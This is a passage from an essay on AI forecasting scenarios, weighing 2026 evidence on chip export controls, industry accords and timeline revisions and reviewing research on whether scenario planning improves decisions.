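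Talks with China are weak evidence because governments give up little by holding them. Governments heading for a treaty would hold talks, but so might governments heading for a race. Restricting chips requires them to give up more. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays reports that Nvidia, which had already stopped selling AI chips to China, also stopped shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its rules. Kokotajlo describes very strict export controls as a mild version of Plan B. The digest also relays a Bloomberg report that banned Nvidia chips turned up in at least two Chinese data centres. This seems to count against Plan A, which needs inspectors to find nearly every chip, although those inspectors would have customer records and a right of entry.

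The Associated Press described the White House accord of September as a promise by technology companies to police themselves. If an author thinks a good and a bad outcome equally likely, and gives such an accord a 40% chance in the good case and 35% in the bad one, its signing raises the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 53%. An accord with inspectors and fines might get 30% and 5%, and signing it would raise the chance of the good outcome to 86%. Later steps went a little further. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the company in some form, and that Dario Amodei has set out five things AI legislation should contain.

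Zvi's November roundup also says that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. AI progress may still level off, as in the British Slow Burn scenario, but it hadn't by then. The proof doesn't show whether hospitals can switch their AI off.

Kokotajlo revised his own probabilities early in this period. The interviewer read out the new figures on a Lawfare podcast recorded on 3 August. The Hugging Face attack had led Kokotajlo to raise the chance of Plan A, a verified slowdown under a treaty with China, from 15% to 18%, and to lower the chance of Plan D, an all-out race, from 30% to 20%. The other seven points must have gone to the remaining options. He was also encouraged by a petition, broadly endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which 1,000 employees of AI companies said that governments should be able to slow AI down. The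 figures don't reflect the pause, the talks, the accord or the latest chip restrictions, which all came after the interview.

### When to revise

The author should **move a date** when events arrive in the scenario's order but at a different speed. The author should judge the speed by several measures, because a single one can mislead, as revenue and SWE-bench did in 2025. Kokotajlo's median date was 2027 when he began writing AI 2027, 2028 when it came out, as late as 2030 at the end of 2025, and about 2028 again by August. Such changes are fine if each is explained and readers can see the old dates, but the milestone has to stay the same. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that replaces a company's programmers, while the November forecast for 2027 is for AI that replaces its researchers.

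Reviewing scenarios on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, makes it harder to put off an unwelcome change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi complains that many people who revised their dates after METR's report on Anthropic should have done so months earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and argues that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027 or if it fails when AI takes longer.

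Authors should **drop a scenario** when a step it depends on can no longer happen before the horizon. Not every missed step rules a scenario out. For example, China hasn't merged its AI projects, but its best models are only about seven months behind, so the race in AI 2027 could still happen. Authors will be tempted to excuse every miss this way, so they should write down in advance what would make them drop the scenario. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one as wrong (that open-source models would fade), and states what evidence would change each verdict.

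**Factors need rewriting** when one of them turns out to combine two things that change separately. The British government's scientists rewrote theirs to separate the use of AI from its effect on jobs. Capability may be the next factor to split. AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but, on Naam's evidence, struggles with long and messy research tasks is hard to place on a scale from 1 to 5. An author could use one scale for problems whose answers a computer can check and another for everything else.

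Whatever authors change in a forecast, they should keep the old version online with its date. They should also say under what conditions the forecast no longer applies. Since August, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments impose a long pause in 2027, a missed date will not count against the forecast, so readers need to know how long a pause must last to void it.

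### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Grading scenarios for accuracy doesn't settle whether the exercise is worth doing, since people may prepare well because of an inaccurate scenario or get no help from an accurate one. Researchers have studied that question mainly in business, with mixed results.

Most of the experiments use students. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) found that working with scenarios led people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. Wider ranges help people who were overconfident, but they don't necessarily improve decisions. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) compared the method with ordinary planning tools and found that it improved decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. However, students working on an invented company have no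 budget or career at stake, and nobody follows up ten years later to see what they did.

Presenting good and bad outcomes in pairs may make people's forecasts worse. In another experiment, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked people to forecast demand for products and decide how much to make. They found that providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could harm both the forecasts and the production decisions. Forecasting product demand is very different from forecasting the future of AI, but Philip Tetlock also found that considering vivid stories made experts' forecasts worse.

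Studies of real companies avoid the artificial setting, but the companies decide for themselves whether to use scenarios. *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?* (Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, 2001) found some signs that scenario planning went with better financial results among British water companies and IT consultancies, but the companies that used scenarios may already have been richer or better run.

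Researchers can also test the scenarios themselves against history. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that generates scenarios and gave it the state of relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. Its scenarios put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that did go to war in the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three. Its shipping scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. The result is impressive but not conclusive, since the researchers wrote the program's rules after the wars had started and may have been influenced by knowing about them. The test also doesn't show that a government with these scenarios would have acted differently.

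Kokotajlo's favourite example on the Lawfare podcast shows why that matters. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese commanders tested their plan in a war game. The officer playing the Americans had their fleet wait to the north, and he won. The commanders dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know an attack was coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

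A better study of AI scenarios would measure what people do. Researchers could recruit 60 hospital groups and choose half of them at random to spend two days on a scenario in which their AI supplier fails. The other half would spend two days on ordinary planning. A year later, the researchers would run an unannounced drill at all 60 and time how long each could keep treating patients without its AI supplier.
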